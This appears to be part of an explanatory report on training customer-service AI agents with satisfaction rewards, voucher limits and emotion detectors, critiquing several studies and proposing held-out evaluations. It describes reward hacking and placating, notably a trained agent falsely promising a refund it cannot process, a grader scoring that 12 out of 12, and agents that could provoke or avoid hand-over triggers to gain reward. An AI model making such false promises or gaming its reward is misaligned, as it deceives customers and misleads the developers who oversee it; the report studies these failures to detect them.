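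| Training | Conversations with a voucher | Satisfaction (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.5% | 2.13 |
| Supervised, on past service conversations | 41.7% | 2.00 |
| Reward for turn quality only | 41.2% | 2.42 |
| Satisfaction and turn quality, no penalty | 38.8% | 2.60 |
| The same, with a fixed penalty | 24.6% | 2.52 |
| The same, with the self-adjusting penalty | 30.8% | 2.74 |

The researchers say the agent trained without a penalty maximised satisfaction by giving out too much compensation. Their figures don't support this well. That agent gave vouchers half as often as the untrained model and slightly less often than the supervised one, yet its customers were more satisfied. If it had learned to raise satisfaction through compensation, its voucher rate should have gone up.

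The larger models show no clear link between vouchers and satisfaction either. In the hard conversations, GPT-4.1 gave vouchers in 70.0% and scored 1.91. Qwen3-235B and LongCat-Flash both gave them in over 90%, but Qwen3-235B scored lower than GPT-4.1, at 1.73, and LongCat-Flash scored higher, at 2.18. A customer who insists on a refund may not want a voucher.

These comparisons can't show what a voucher does for one customer. Agents may give vouchers mostly when a conversation is already going badly, which would hide any benefit. The researchers could measure the effect by replaying the same conversations with and without a voucher and comparing the final scores.

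The self-adjusting penalty seems to have reduced vouchers without making customers less satisfied. With 240 test conversations per agent, the fall in vouchers from 38.8% to 30.8% is a little under two standard errors, and the rise in satisfaction from 2.60 to 2.74 could be chance. The evidence against a fixed penalty is weaker. The researchers say it severely harmed the customer's experience, but satisfaction under it was 2.52, only 0.08 lower than with no penalty, and the final agent's score varied by about 0.10 between tests. They also describe only one fixed penalty, and a lower one might have worked as well as the self-adjusting penalty.

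The final 7B agent slightly exceeded the limit, giving vouchers in 34.6% of conversations in the easier setting. A 14B version stayed below 30% in both settings, with satisfaction of 3.05 and 3.21.

Some independent evidence suggests that training did more than make the agents more agreeable. The researchers also ran them on τ²-bench, whose checks don't depend on customers' moods. The 7B agent solved 21.1% of retail tasks, compared with 15.8% for the supervised agent, and both sizes of model also improved in the airline and telecoms tests. Most of these gains are a few percentage points.

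Under a limit on the total number of vouchers, a voucher for a meal that never arrived counts the same as one that quiets a customer with no valid complaint. The agent earns the most reward by giving vouchers to the customers whose satisfaction will rise most, who may not be the customers the company owes. The turn grades partly correct this by giving the agent zero on company rules when it offers a voucher without enough evidence.

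#### A promise costs no voucher

In one published conversation, a customer complained about the taste of a meal, refused to send a photograph and demanded a refund. The trained 7B agent had instructions saying it could not process refunds, but it replied, "I will initiate the refund process immediately". The customer's final satisfaction was 2 out of 5.

This is reply (b) in a food-delivery setting. The reply didn't count against the voucher limit because the agent issued no voucher. A language model graded the conversation's logic 12 out of 12, even though its instructions were to deduct a point for refund promises. The paper presents the conversation as an example of principled adherence to procedure.

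In another published example, the model that grades individual turns scored a similar refund promise zero on all four principles. So a language model can catch this error, but a developer can't assume it always will. Neither the voucher rate nor the satisfaction score shows how often the trained agents made such promises.

### Penalties on validation

A developer could instead penalise replies that echo or endorse the customer's feelings. Jiao, Murali and Afroogh (2026), in *AI Empathy Erodes Cognitive Autonomy in Younger Users*, propose a penalty on emotional mirroring:

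reward = helpfulness − 0.1 × max(0, similarity − 0.3)

Software represents the sentiment of the user's message and of the reply as two lists of numbers and measures their similarity, where 1 is a perfect match. A similarity of up to 0.3 brings no penalty, so the agent has no reason to become hostile. Above 0.3, the penalty is 0.1 times the excess, so a similarity of 0.8 brings a penalty of 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05.

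Jiao and colleagues have not tested their proposal, which is for young people seeking emotional support. It would do little at a refund desk, because the largest possible penalty is 0.07 and the false promise leads the correct refusal by 0.3. The false promise might also avoid the penalty, because "Good news, your refund is on its way" does not mirror an angry message. A sympathetic refusal that acknowledged the customer's frustration would be more likely to incur it.

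Shapira and colleagues' penalty on agreement fits the refund problem better because it applies only when the user believes something false. They calculated it separately for each message, but note that this would take too much computation at scale and might not carry over to new messages. They therefore also propose a single penalty for all messages with a false belief, set so that agreement does not rise on average. A language model, a small trained classifier or a probe of the model's internal activity could detect the agreement.

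Shapira and colleagues' exact correction is still untested. Papadatos and Freedman's similar penalty reduced sycophancy, but Zhang and colleagues' penalties on endorsement had inconsistent effects. Shapira and colleagues think reducing agreement is fairly easy once a reliable detector exists, and that the harder question is whether developers can do so without losing the other benefits of training.

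Penalties for breaking specific rules have a better record, since they made the bank's agent more accurate. Reviewers of that agent flagged ignoring a customer's frustration as one of its errors. A check for that error depends on what the agent did, so the agent can pass by acknowledging the frustration and then refusing correctly, even if the customer stays angry.

### Emotion as an input

An agent can use an emotion score to choose its next reply without being rewarded for raising the score. A detector's mistake then affects one reply but does not teach the agent to repeat whatever caused the mistake.

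Feng and colleagues compared three agents with and without emotion in their harder booking test. None of these versions had an emotion reward. The first was only told to consider the customer's emotions, while the other two learned from examples to label the customer's emotion and choose a suitable manner.

| Agent | Success | Sentiment | Content errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, instructed | 32.3% → 32.0% | 0.229 → 0.230 | not measured |
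| Llama 2, trained on labels | 33.0% → 34.2% | 0.214 → 0.250 | 5.11% → 3.68% |
| LUSTER with Llama 3.2, trained on labels | 54.4% → 54.7% | 0.327 → 0.342 | 1.69% → 1.50% |

The instruction had no measurable effect. Training on labels made simulated customers somewhat happier and reduced errors, but the changes in task success were no larger than chance would produce. LUSTER's emotion reward raised sentiment much further, but it also increased content errors. The labels covered both the customer's emotion and the agent's manner, so the comparison doesn't show which of the two helped.

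A high score for anger or distress can also change how the agent behaves. In another untested proposal, Jiao and colleagues suggest a classifier that switches the model to a more neutral mode when a user is highly agitated. In that mode, the model would have to support its statements with evidence and could not validate the user unconditionally. They expect false alarms to make some harmless conversations colder, but would accept this because they consider missed cases more harmful.

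For a service agent, the obvious response to an angry customer is to hand over to a human agent. The bank's agent can already do this when a request needs more authority than it has. Whether it should also hand over when a customer is angry would depend on how accurately the detector recognises anger. In the eye clinic's calls, the most sensitive setting raised 100 alarms on one-word answers, and only 23 were correct. A company that handed over after every such alarm would make about three unnecessary transfers for each useful one. That may be acceptable if each transfer costs little, and a human agent can at least recognise a false alarm.

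A hand-over trigger can bring emotion back into the reward. If the agent gets more reward for conversations that end without a human agent, it benefits from keeping customers just calm enough not to set off the trigger, and false promises are an effective way to do that. The developer could attach no reward or penalty to these hand-overs, but the agent could then avoid the penalty for a failed conversation by letting the customer get angry enough to set off the trigger.

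### What to keep out of training

To detect placating, a developer needs measures that the agent has never trained on. Stoianov and colleagues used expert reviews of live conversations, repeat contact within 48 hours and a randomised trial, and kept all three out of the reward. They aimed for critical errors in fewer than 5% of reviewed segments. Reviewers also checked the facts in 800 conversations from each of two agents and found unsupported claims in 5.0% of the supervised agent's answers and 0.6% of the final agent's.

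A test can become less reliable when developers repeatedly use it to make choices about an agent, even if they never train on it. The researchers repeatedly used the same 500 past conversations to choose between rewards and versions of the agent, and they warn that this may have inflated the results on that set. A developer should therefore set aside some cases for testing only the final version.

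Those cases should include many in which the most pleasing reply is wrong, such as refund requests after the deadline, bookings that fail because of an error the customer can't see, and lost parcels with no news. Some customers should ask for a straight answer. Reviewers, or a program with access to the records, can then compare what the agent said with what it could do.

The developer should also report mood separately for solved and unsolved problems. The table shows two invented agents that both appear to improve on the original.

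| | Problems solved | Mood when solved (0–1) | Mood when unsolved (0–1) | Average mood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 60% | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| Agent that solves more | 75% | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| Agent that placates | 55% | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.68 |

Customers' average mood is highest with the placating agent because it makes those with unsolved problems much happier. That alone doesn't prove a fault, since an agent can be kinder to people it can't help. The developer should also ask some of those customers for another rating after they learn the outcome. If their mood has fallen sharply by then, the agent probably gave them false hope.
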